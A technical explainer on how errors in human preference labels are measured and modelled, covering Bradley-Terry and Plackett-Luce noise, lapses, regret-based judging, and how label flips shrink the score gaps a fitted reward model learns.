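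The 63% agreement rate can't be converted into a misranking rate, because it treats "tie" as a third possible answer. If one judge calls a pair a tie and another slightly prefers the better answer, they count as disagreeing, but neither has ranked the worse answer first. On the first question of each conversation, there were 721 comparisons between two human votes, and 479 remained after the researchers dropped those with ties. The two agreement rates imply that when at least one judge voted for a tie, both did so only about 27% of the time, so people often disagree about which pairs are close.

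The researchers also showed some judges GPT-4's verdict when it differed from their own. The judges called that verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Their willingness to change may reflect real mistakes, weak preferences or deference to a plausible argument. In the other two thirds of cases, they kept their original choice, often while granting that the opposite choice was reasonable, which suggests that not every disagreement is an error.

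The same paper does include crowd votes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots. The reference standard for these votes is GPT-4, which agreed with 87% of them after the researchers excluded ties. The other 13% is disagreement with a language model, so it is again not an error rate.

### Where the 39% figure comes from

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a higher estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They estimate that 38.97% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons between chatbot answers, which researchers often use to train reward models. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that compares each recorded label with a classifier's prediction and flags labels that look wrong, rather than from people re-judging the comparisons. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples.

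The reference standard is thus a classifier's prediction. Pan and colleagues work with point-wise reward models, which estimate the score of a single answer without using the other answer in the comparison. Their 321,600 samples are also twice the roughly 161,000 training comparisons that Gao and colleagues count in Anthropic's data. This suggests that Pan and colleagues split each comparison into two samples, with the chosen answer labelled good and the rejected answer labelled bad.

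Splitting pairs this way creates apparent errors even if every human choice was right, because the better of two poor answers is labeled "good" and the worse of two excellent answers is labeled "bad". Suppose both answers in every pair are drawn at random from one pool, and the classifier is given each answer's exact quality but not that of the answer it was paired with. An answer that is better than 80% of the pool wins 80% of its comparisons, so the classifier predicts a win and is wrong 20% of the time. Averaged over the whole pool, its best predictions contradict 25% of the correct labels. Cleanlab doesn't flag every contradiction, so one can't just subtract 25 from 39, but a large part of the 39% could arise without any human error.

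The other datasets that Pan and colleagues checked fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, all of which include a rating for each answer. It flagged 47.8% in SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, consists of comparisons.

HH-RLHF may still be noisier than most. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on data with added label flips, and the models' predicted probabilities collapsed towards 50% sooner on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF. They suggest that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. They also found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are more similar in meaning than those in an UltraFeedback pair. If many HH-RLHF pairs were nearly tied in quality, that would explain both findings, but two answers can be similar in meaning and still differ greatly in quality if one gets a crucial fact wrong.

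### The same person on nearly the same prompt

Comparing a person's judgements with their own earlier ones excludes disagreements caused by differences in taste between people. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-repeats in PRISM, where annotators scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where they scored how harmful prompts were, both on a 100-point scale. They called two scores from the same annotator inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts within annotators. 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

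Most of the prompts were similar but not identical. The researchers matched them by embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and required a similarity of 0.9 out of a maximum of 1 for PRISM but only 0.7 for PluriHarms. The lower threshold makes the PluriHarms figure hard to interpret. That figure rests on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt should score as more harmful. Those four pairs supplied 392 of the 673 observations, so a difference of 15 points was often sensible. On the three pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

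These are also scores, which can change without changing the ranking. Someone who scores two replies 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Friday, has lowered each score by 20 points but ranked the replies the same way. The closest figure to a misranking rate comes from the four PluriHarms pairs with different meanings. In 31 of the 392 observations (7.9%), the annotator scored the milder prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points. This count relies on the researchers' judgment of which prompt was milder, and it leaves out smaller reversals.

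In 44 of the inconsistent cases in PRISM, a person had scored exactly the same exchange more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning the content gave the person no basis for a preference. This resembles the guessing that the Plackett-Luce model predicts at near-ties, except that here the person is unsure what score a single reply deserves. All 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so they show how large a contradiction can be but not how often one occurs.

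### Twelve people and twenty potatoes

To test whether judges err more often on near-ties, a researcher needs a measure of the gap in quality that doesn't come from the judges' own choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry reward model can represent split votes only by shrinking the difference between two scores. If the researcher used those scores to decide which pairs were close, the test would be circular, because the close pairs would have the most disagreement by construction.

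*Model-based learning from preference data* (Liu, Crispino and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which twelve people ranked 20 potatoes on a table from heaviest to lightest by eye, without talking to each other. The researchers then weighed the potatoes, which gave them an independent measure of the true order and the gaps in grams.

As a group, the twelve people clearly identified the three heaviest potatoes and the two lightest, but they disagreed about the order of three in the middle that differed by only a few grams. Gap-dependent noise predicts this pattern, but the evidence is not conclusive because the Mallows model also predicts better results at the ends, where people can misplace the heaviest or lightest potato in only one direction.

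One potato, Q, does not fit the pattern, because most of the twelve people ranked it too high. Independent errors around the true weight would rarely make most people err in the same direction, unless Q weighed almost as much as the potatoes just above it. Its shape may have made it look heavier than it was. A Plackett-Luce model of perceived weight could describe these rankings well and still put the potatoes in the wrong order by measured weight.

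Liu and colleagues used the data to compare the Plackett-Luce and Mallows models. They combined the twelve rankings into one estimated ranking with each model and measured its average squared distance, in places, from the true order. The Plackett-Luce estimate scored 1.45, which corresponds to a typical displacement of about 1.2 places. The model gave high certainty only for the two lightest potatoes. The Mallows model gave higher certainty, but this was not always justified. Two of its three versions, which differ in how they measure the distance between rankings, wrongly put Q in fifth place with high confidence.

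When the researchers kept only each person's top few potatoes, seven on average, the Mallows estimate was closer to the truth than the Plackett-Luce estimate in all ten random samples. They also broke the rankings into pairs. The Bradley-Terry model did considerably worse than the Mallows model with fewer than about 30% of the 190 possible pairs per person, and about as well with more.

This tests the error model only indirectly, because a model can recover the right order while being wrong about how errors are distributed. Liu and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate the methods, not rank them. They suspect the Mallows model did better partly because it searches only among possible orders, whereas the other models must estimate a continuous number for each potato. A direct test would count how many of the twelve people reversed each pair, then check whether the count depends more on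 the difference in grams or on the number of places between the two potatoes.

The potato data are still the most direct evidence here about human error, since the right answer and the gap in weight are both known. But they come from twelve people and one bag, and judging weight by eye is a simpler task than judging which of two essays is more helpful.

### Agreement by stated strength of preference

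For text, researchers often ask annotators how strongly they prefer one answer and treat a slight preference as a sign of a near-tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side again in 17 of the 29 cases they had first called "slightly better" (59%). The overall rate of 68% over 75 comparisons implies that they did so in 34 of the other 46 (74%). The difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. The cases where they didn't choose the same side also include both reversals and changes to "about the same", and those changes are more likely when the first preference was slight.

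If stated strength reliably separated near-ties from easy pairs, the difference could be much larger. With β = 1, two judges would agree 38 percentage points more often at a quality gap of 3 than at a gap of 0.5.

A smaller difference wouldn't necessarily be evidence against gap-dependent noise. Stated strength reflects the gap a person perceived, including any mistake they made. An annotator who overlooks a good paragraph in one answer may strongly prefer the other. People may also use the word "strong" differently, and when a strong preference is a matter of taste, a second annotator may have the opposite taste.

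Noise may also depend on more than the gap. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) allows each prompt its own noise level, so the probability of an error depends on the gap divided by that level. A vague request might then produce many errors even when one answer is much better. Binary choices can't distinguish this from a small gap with ordinary noise, because their probabilities depend only on the ratio of the gap to the noise. This makes it difficult to test the Plackett-Luce assumption of equal noise using preference labels alone.

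### Agreement when one system is clearly better

The difference between two chatbots' overall performance is another rough measure of how close their responses are in quality. According to Shen and colleagues, the developers of Meta's language model Llama 2 found that annotators agree less often as two responses become more similar in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts comparing long answers to research questions also agreed less when the systems that produced the answers were close in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the researchers kept only three systems, one strong, one middling and one weak.

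Both findings come from human judgments and support the central claim, but neither checks those judgments against a known correct ranking. People may agree less on close pairs because they make more errors, or because taste decides the choice when the answers are similar in quality. The gap in overall quality between two chatbots is also only a rough guide to the gap between their answers to a single prompt. A weak chatbot can match a strong one on an easy question, and two evenly matched chatbots can give answers of very different quality to the same prompt.

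Evidence about models is less direct. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, agreement between GPT-4 and people, with ties excluded, rose from 70% for evenly matched chatbots to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The 30% disagreement on evenly matched chatbots could come from errors by people, GPT-4 or both. People would be wrong 30% of the time on those pairs if GPT-4 were always right, and about 18% of the time if both erred independently at the same rate.

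The figure of nearly 100% is more informative. If people made independent errors at a constant rate of 11%, even a perfect judge could agree with them only 89% of the time. Near-perfect agreement on unequal pairs is therefore evidence against a constant error rate near 11%, unless GPT-4 and the people made the same mistakes. But the figure is too imprecise to rule out a small minimum error rate, such as the 5% that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

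Similarly, a reward model's low accuracy on close pairs is consistent with frequent human errors but doesn't measure how frequent they are. If the model matches 60% of the human labels on these pairs, it could be choosing the better answer every time while 40% of the labels are wrong, or the labels could all be right while the model misses small differences. If 20% of the labels were wrong and the model's errors were independent of the human errors, the model would be right about 67% of the time.

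### Slow answers as a sign of a close pair

People tend to answer more slowly when a choice is hard. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology, connects this to errors. A person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A larger gap in quality makes the evidence drift faster towards the better option, so the person answers sooner and is more often right. If the two thresholds are equally far from the starting point and the drift is proportional to the gap, the probability of an error follows the Bradley-Terry formula. The average decision time, as a fraction of the time for an exact tie, is

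tanh(β · d / 2) / (β · d / 2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

| β · d | Probability of a misranking | Average decision time, relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 92% |
| 2 | 12% | 76% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 39% |

As β · d rises from 0 (an exact tie) to 1, the error rate falls by almost half, but the average response time falls by only 8%. Even in this idealised model, response times are much more useful for telling easy pairs from hard ones than for ranking near-ties by difficulty.

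Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) introduce *ResponseRank*, a method for training on signals such as response times. They note that faster responses often indicate stronger preferences, but that real response times also depend on the annotator's usual speed and the complexity of the task. They consider the relationship most reliable within a single annotator or a similar context. The response times in their tests are simulated, some with a drift-diffusion model, so the tests can't show that human errors follow the gap in quality.

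Reading behaviour suggests why a single response time is ambiguous. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the researchers interpret as indecision. But annotators who re-read the text agreed more often. Both habits take extra time, so a slow answer can come from someone who finds the two responses too close to rank or from someone who is checking carefully.

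## Human errors that the Plackett-Luce model does not describe

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of a misranking depends only on the quality gap and the judge's inverse temperature. Real judges depart from this pattern. They sometimes get easy pairs wrong, find some near-ties easy, and disagree with each other about what is good. They may also judge by a different standard from the learner's.

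### Errors that persist at any gap

A lapse is an error unrelated to how hard the comparison is, such as answering without watching the clips. Christiano and colleagues allowed for lapses by assuming that 10% of answers are random, so the error rate in their model never falls below 5%, however much the clips differ in reward.

Lapses are hard to measure in published data because researchers often remove the people who make them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked people recruited online to compare short clips of a delivery van on a grid map. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually lost 1 or 2 per step. They discarded the answers of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, taking this as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. This filter is sensible,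 but it can also remove people who lapse only occasionally. Someone with a 5% error floor who judged ten pairs involving a sheep would get at least one wrong 40% of the time. Human errors at large gaps will therefore look rarer in the remaining data than they are.

A learner that ignores lapses underestimates large score gaps. Suppose A is better than B by 5, B is better than C by 5, β = 1 and 10% of the answers are random. The judge errs on 5.6% of the A–B and B–C pairs and 5.0% of the A–C pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an error rate of 5.6% implies a score difference of 2.8. A and C should then differ by 5.6, which implies an error rate of only 0.35% instead of 5.0%, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best fit ranks the three correctly but puts A above B and B above C by only about 2.25, less than half the true gap.

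### Similar options can be easier to compare

In a well-known objection to Luce's axiom, a traveller drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. When a blue bus, identical apart from its colour, joins the route, the traveller presumably still drives half the time and splits the other half evenly between the two buses. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although the axiom requires them to stay the same. Yellott's drinks example avoids this problem because he copied every drink equally. If a person ranks three equally good chatbot answers and two are paraphrases of each other, the other answer may come first half the time, while the Plackett-Luce model predicts that it will come first one third of the time.

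Similarity between options also makes the model inaccurate when people compare only two at a time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Suppose A is an essay, A* is the same essay with one factual error corrected, and B is a different essay that is very slightly better than both. People can hardly decide between B and either version, so the model predicts nearly even odds between A* and A, but nearly everyone prefers A*.

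| Comparison | Share of people choosing the first | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A* over A | 95% | 79% |
| B over A* | 51% | 35% |
| B over A | 52% | 68% |

With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the fitted model ranks A* first, although most people prefer B to A*. The correction is easy to see, so nearly everyone prefers the corrected essay, and the fitted model therefore overestimates how much the correction improves it. A reward model could overvalue other easily noticed differences in the same way.

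Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo reported psychological evidence for this effect in 1969. People judged which of two figures had the larger area more accurately when the figures had similar shapes. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes an explanation by the economist Paulo Natenzon, in which the judge's errors about similar options are correlated. Someone who overestimates an essay will overestimate its corrected version by nearly the same amount, so the two errors mostly cancel in the comparison. With the Gaussian noise from earlier, the difference between two independent errors had a standard deviation of 1.7, so the judge errs 45% of the time at a gap of 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation falls to 0.17 and the judge errs only 12% of the time at the same gap.

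Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the ease of a comparison rises with the ratio

(difference in value) / (dissimilarity).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the numerator of this ratio. In Shubatt and Yang's theory, comparisons are easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect, because the judge then has nothing to trade off. Suppose the first answer in one pair wins by 1 point on accuracy and ties on brevity. In a second pair, the first answer wins by 3 points on accuracy but loses by 2 on brevity. The first answer is 1 point better overall in both pairs. If dissimilarity is the sum of the differences on each feature, the ratio is 1 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second, so the second comparison should be much harder.

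Shubatt and Yang apply the theory to choices between lotteries, between payments at different times and between options with several attributes. It is less certain that the theory predicts errors in comparisons of robot clips or chatbot answers. Similar answers also tend to be close in quality, which makes them harder to compare. A researcher would therefore have to hold the quality gap fixed to see the effect of similarity.

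### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Most learners that train on clips assume that a clip's quality is the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people respond more to regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)],

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position. A clip in which every decision is optimal has a regret of zero.

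Suppose a van receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its destination, and two clips each start five steps away and last two steps. In clip A the van drives towards the destination. In clip B it drives away but passes over a coin worth 1. The summed reward is −2 for clip A and −1 for clip B. But A ends three steps from the destination and B ends seven steps away, so their regrets are 0 and 3. A judge who favors lower regret, with β = 1, chooses A 95% of the time. This means 95% of the judge's labels are wrong if the reference standard is summed reward.

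Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the van's rewards, then tested the idea on 1,812 comparisons those people made. They fitted both accounts with the same logistic formula and measured the average cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons.

| Assumption about what people compare | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every choice is 50:50) | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret did better than summed reward, although neither predicted individual choices especially well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. This is fairly good evidence that summed reward doesn't fully explain people's preferences, but it comes from one grid map, and the participants had learned what every square was worth. Regret may describe people less well when they can't tell what the best behaviour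 would be.

Someone who judges by regret can still make errors of the Bradley-Terry kind, because only the definition of quality has changed. The problem arises when the learner uses the wrong definition. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a learner that fits summed reward to labels based on regret. This learner instead learns the "optimal advantage" of each action, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. If it recovers these values exactly, a robot that maximises them will still act optimally.

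However, comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether every step's reward should be higher by some constant, because the constant cancels. In a task that ends at the goal, a constant that makes each step's reward positive can reward the robot for never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward learner performed catastrophically in such tasks unless they added a fix. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by training the policy directly on regret. It uses a version of reinforcement learning in which an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives that action, so these log-probabilities can replace rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula.

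People may also give some moments in a clip more weight than others. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found that people judging a past experience rely heavily on its most intense moment and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. Someone who judged clips this way might prefer a clip with rewards of 1, 1 and 3 to one with rewards of 3, 3 and 0, although the second has the higher total. Lee and colleagues' benchmark includes a simulated teacher that gives more weight to the end of a clip.

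*Preference Transformer* (2023) used three-second clips that the researchers labelled themselves, following instructions that gave some events priority over distance travelled. For a one-legged hopping robot, an unsteady landing counted against a clip even if the robot travelled further. Their labels often disagreed with labels computed from the simulator's reward. In one pair of clips, the simulator's reward was higher for a four-legged robot that was closer to the goal, but the human labeller preferred the other clip because the first robot had flipped over.

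Much of the apparent noise in the human labels seems to have been information that the standard reward model, which scores each moment separately, could not represent. The researchers trained policies on both human and computed labels and scored them by the simulator's reward. With the standard model, the average score on the hopping and walking tasks was 80 with computed labels and 62 with human labels. With a reward model that also considers what happened earlier in the clip, the average was still 80 with computed labels but rose to 84 with human labels. Results varied a lot between runs.

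### Labels that are wrong more than half the time

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that human labels contradicted the simulator's reward 60% of the time in one dataset, pen-human, and 55% of the time in another, pen-cloned. Both datasets come from Adroit, a group of simulated tasks in which a robotic hand handles objects such as a pen. The paper calls the labels exceptionally noisy. But under the Plackett-Luce model judges do no worse than guess, so a rate above 50% needs some other explanation.

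One possibility is chance. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which used the same labels, describes datasets of 100 to 500 labels per task. If the labels were pure guesses, high error rates would occur by luck this often:

| Number of labels | At least 60% wrong | At least 55% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8% | 18% |
| 500 | Less than 0.001% | 1.4% |

Chance could explain the 55%, and with only 100 labels it might explain the 60%, but only if the labellers guessed on practically every pair. If their true error rate were 40%, fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 100 labels would contain 60 or more errors.

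If labellers judge by a different standard from the reward, their labels could contradict it at any rate up to 100%, as with the van and the coin. For instance, if the labellers favoured a steady grip and the simulator mostly rewarded the pen's direction, careful labels could contradict the reward more often than they matched it.

The data could also be faulty. If someone recorded the two sides in the wrong order, the true error rates would be 40% and 45%, still high. If the labels were attached to the wrong clips, they would be unrelated to the reward and wrong about 50% of the time.

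Ties could also account for some of the contradictions. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* calls the Adroit reward sparse (zero most of the time), so many short clips may have exactly the same total. If 40% of the pairs were ties, the analysis counted every label on them as a contradiction, and the labellers erred on a third of the other pairs, the reported rate would be 60%. Yang and colleagues give neither the number of labels nor a rule for ties in their analysis of the noise, so we can't choose between these explanations.

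The training results make simple carelessness a less convincing explanation. On a scale where an expert scores 100, Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned after training on these labels. A standard algorithm, IQL, scored 54 and 51 in the 2023 experiments when given the simulator's reward. The labels may therefore contain useful information that the noise rate doesn't capture. But the robot also learned from recordings that include human demonstrations, and a policy that stays close to good demonstrations can score well whatever the labels are. Training the same method on shuffled or reversed labels would help distinguish these possibilities. Without that test, the 60% and 55% are poor estimates of how often people make mistakes.

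### Opposed tastes that look like noise

Suppose that 70% of judges always prefer a fast robot to a slow one and the other 30% always prefer the slow one. Nobody makes an error, but a learner that pools the labels estimates a 30% error rate, the same as for a single judge with β · d = 0.85. It infers that the fast robot is slightly better and that people find the choice hard.

When judges disagree with each other but each is consistent, the Plackett-Luce model wrongly treats their disagreement as random error. Asking the judges again would reveal the mistake, because each would give the same answers. Rankings of three or more options can also reveal it. Suppose half the judges rank fast above medium above slow, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits 50:50, so the model fitted to pairs treats the three options as equal. It predicts that medium will come first a third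 of the time, but no judge ranks it first.

Pooling people's answers can also favour the wrong option. Suppose A is better than B by 1 for 60% of people and worse by 5 for the other 40%. If everyone answers correctly by their own standard, the learner ranks A first, even though B is better by 1.4 on average. This happens because each label records which option is better but not by how much.

Chua, Lee and colleagues argue in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) that reward learning often treats legitimate disagreement as noise. They asked 20 Malaysian participants whether chatbot answers to locally relevant prompts were acceptable. Three participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. Training on only the most accepted answer would discard the others.

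The 79% doesn't show that the judges held distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if each judgement had been an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers. The judges' written reasons are better evidence of such viewpoints. Two acceptable answers can also differ in quality, so a forced choice between them needn't be arbitrary. The study does show that a rejected answer in a preference dataset may be one that most people would accept.

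Some reward models can represent disagreement about an answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that predicts a probability for each possible rating of an answer instead of a single score. For a divisive answer, these probabilities can have one peak near the top of the scale and another near the bottom. The Gumbel noise behind the Bradley-Terry model allows only one peak. The newer model still draws the ratings of the two answers being compared independently, so it doesn't reflect that someone who likes one fast robot will probably like another.

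### When a wrong model still gives the right order

The Plackett-Luce model is simple and quick to fit, and a learner that only has to find the best option may not need accurate choice probabilities. Lapses distort the probabilities on easy pairs but don't change which option usually wins. When judges compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their total number of wins. That order is correct if, for any two options, the better one is more likely to beat every third option. The three essays did not meet this condition, because A* beat A more reliably than B did.

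Knox and colleagues' data offer some support for this defence. With batches of about 180 labels or more, both the summed-reward learner and the regret learner always reached near-optimal behaviour. With roughly 20 to 90 labels, the regret learner succeeded more often. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward learner. Without those pairs, the summed-reward learner did worse than a policy that chose its actions at random.

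When actions have uncertain results, even a perfect ranking of outcomes can fail to show which action is better. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action always yields 0, and a risky one has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9, but in both cases people who judge outcomes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing, so their labels would be identical if they never made mistakes. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the frequency of their errors would show how large the prize was, so in this case the learner does depend on the model's error probabilities being right.

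## What wrong labels do to the fitted reward

If a judge's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, a learner that fits the same model recovers the gaps in quality between options as labels accumulate. The errors help, because their frequency shows how large each gap is. Errors that are equally likely whatever the size of the gap are more harmful. The better option of a pair usually still gets the higher score, but the scores move closer together and the learner needs more labels.

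### When the errors follow the model

Minimising the cross-entropy loss is a form of maximum likelihood: training looks for the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable. For a single pair that people compare over and over, the best difference in scores is

s = ln(share of labels for A / share of labels for B).

If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, s approaches β · d as the labels accumulate. After n labels its standard error is about 1 / √(n · p · (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge picks the better option. The earlier options A and B differ in quality by 0.2, so 1,000 labels from a judge with β = 1 would give an estimate of 0.2, plus or minus 0.06. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it approaches the true value as data accumulate. Khetan and Oh credit Simons and Yao with the first proof, in 1999, that maximum likelihood is consistent when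 every option is compared with every other.

Error-free labels would reveal the order of the options but not the sizes of the gaps between them. A perfect judge gives the same labels whether A, B and C have qualities of 2, 1.8 and 0 or of 2, 0.2 and 0. The fit then has no finite solution, because the loss for a pair that always gets the same answer is −ln σ(s), where s is the preferred option's score minus the other's, and this loss keeps falling as s grows. Training pushes the scores apart until a limit on their size or the end of the run stops it, so the final gaps between scores don't measure the differences in quality.

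Some noise is therefore useful for measuring a gap. The standard error as a fraction of the gap is smallest at β · d ≈ 2.4, where the judge errs about 8% of the time. With 1,000 labels, the standard error there is about 5% of the gap, compared with 32% at β · d = 0.2. At β · d = 8, 1,000 labels contain about 0.33 mistakes on average. More than 70% of the time they contain none, in which case the estimated gap is infinite.

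This benefit applies only to the sizes of gaps. A judge who never errs is better for learning just the order. Sizes matter when a policy has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss, as in Knox and colleagues' example of the risky action, and when training balances the reward against a penalty.

Even unlimited labels reveal only the product β · d, because doubling β has the same effect on them as doubling every gap. To find β itself, a researcher needs some pairs whose gaps are known from another source. The ambiguity is harmless for ranking, but it affects language-model training. By the formula behind direct preference optimization, the best policy under a penalty of strength λ gives each answer a probability proportional to

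π₀(answer) · exp(score / λ).

Since the scores are β times the quality, β and λ affect the policy only through their ratio, β / λ. If a company replaces its annotators with people whose β is half as large, the scores shrink by half. This keeps the new policy as close to the starting model as doubling λ would, though the engineers may think they have kept the same settings.

Pooling labels from judges with different β distorts the scale unevenly, because the pooled labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model even when each judge does. Suppose half the labels come from a judge with β = 0.5 and half from one with β = 2. On a pair with a gap of 1, the better option wins 75% of the labels, which gives a fitted score difference of 1.1. On a pair with a gap of 4, it wins 94%, which gives 2.8. The fitted difference is only two and a half times as large for a gap four times as large, because the judge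 with β = 0.5 still makes errors on wide pairs while the other makes almost none.

### How many comparisons the theory asks for

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how fast the estimates improve in a simplified setting. They assume that quality is a weighted sum of k known features, that it lies between −R and R, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with β fixed at 1. The learner has to find the weights. After n comparisons its error is, with high probability, at most proportional to

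(1 / γ) · √(k / n), where γ = 1 / (2 + exp(R) + exp(−R)).

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The constant γ equals p · (1 − p) for a pair with gap R, the quantity in the standard error above, and it shrinks exponentially as R grows. Raising R from 3 to 6 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same bound by about 340. This worst-case figure is probably too pessimistic, because with plenty of data the variance grows only as 1 / γ, which would make the factor 18. Either way, a wide range of quality makes the weights harder to measure, because people make too few errors on the pairs with the largest gaps. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) states a similar rate for rewards with several objectives but only sketches the proof.

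The bound also limits error only along the directions in which the compared options differ. If both answers in every pair have the same length, the labels contain no information about how much people value length, so the bound does not limit the error in the fitted weight on length.

Zhu and colleagues also study two methods for learning from rankings of several options. One fits the Plackett-Luce probability of each whole ranking. The other, used for the language model InstructGPT, splits each ranking into pairs. Khetan and Oh warned about splitting partial rankings, but for complete rankings, Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the right weights and that the full-ranking method has the smaller variance once there is enough data. Splitting works because, under the Plackett-Luce model, each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but it loses some information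 by ignoring how the pairs in a ranking are related.

Splitting rankings into pairs wastes little information when the rankings are short. When all the options are equally good, splitting requires about 4% more rankings than the full-ranking method for three options and 14% more for nine. One ranking of three options gives about as much information as 2.3 separate comparisons, although it contains three pairs. These figures and the full-ranking method's guarantee both assume that people rank from the top down by Luce's rule.

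### Errors at a constant rate

Now add constant-flip noise with a flip rate of e. If the judge would have picked the better option with probability p, the recorded label favours it with probability

p′ = e + (1 − 2e) · p.

For a pair with a clear winner, p is practically 1 and p′ is 1 − e. A learner that fits the plain Bradley-Terry model then settles on a score difference of

s = ln((1 − e) / e),

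however large the real gap is. This ceiling is 2.2 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.85 at 30%. Near-ties shrink much less, by a factor of about 1 − 2e. The table gives the fitted difference for pairs that a learner fits one at a time, with β = 1.

| Quality gap | Fitted gap, no flips | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
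| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.14 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.20 | 0.85 |

The better option still scores higher in every row, because p′ is above one half whenever p is above one half and e is below one half. This agrees with what Shen and colleagues observed when they flipped labels. The reward models kept most of their accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

The shrinkage comes from how strongly each label pulls on the scores. If the model predicts the better option with probability P, the slope of the loss is 1 − P for a correct label, which pushes the scores apart, and P for a wrong one, which pulls them together. The ratio of the two is

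P / (1 − P) = exp(s).

When the fitted rewards of two options differ by 3, a correct label widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.047 and a wrong label narrows it with a gradient of size 0.953, so one wrong label offsets about 20 correct ones. At a gap of 5, one wrong label offsets about 148.

This ratio is right for a judge who follows the model. At a true gap of 3, such a judge makes one error for about every 20 correct labels, so the pushes cancel when the fitted gap is also 3. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a clear pair has only nine correct labels for each wrong one, and the pushes cancel where exp(s) = 9, which gives the ceiling of s = 2.2. A loss that allows for random errors, like the one Christiano and colleagues used, can remove the ceiling if it assumes the right error rate.

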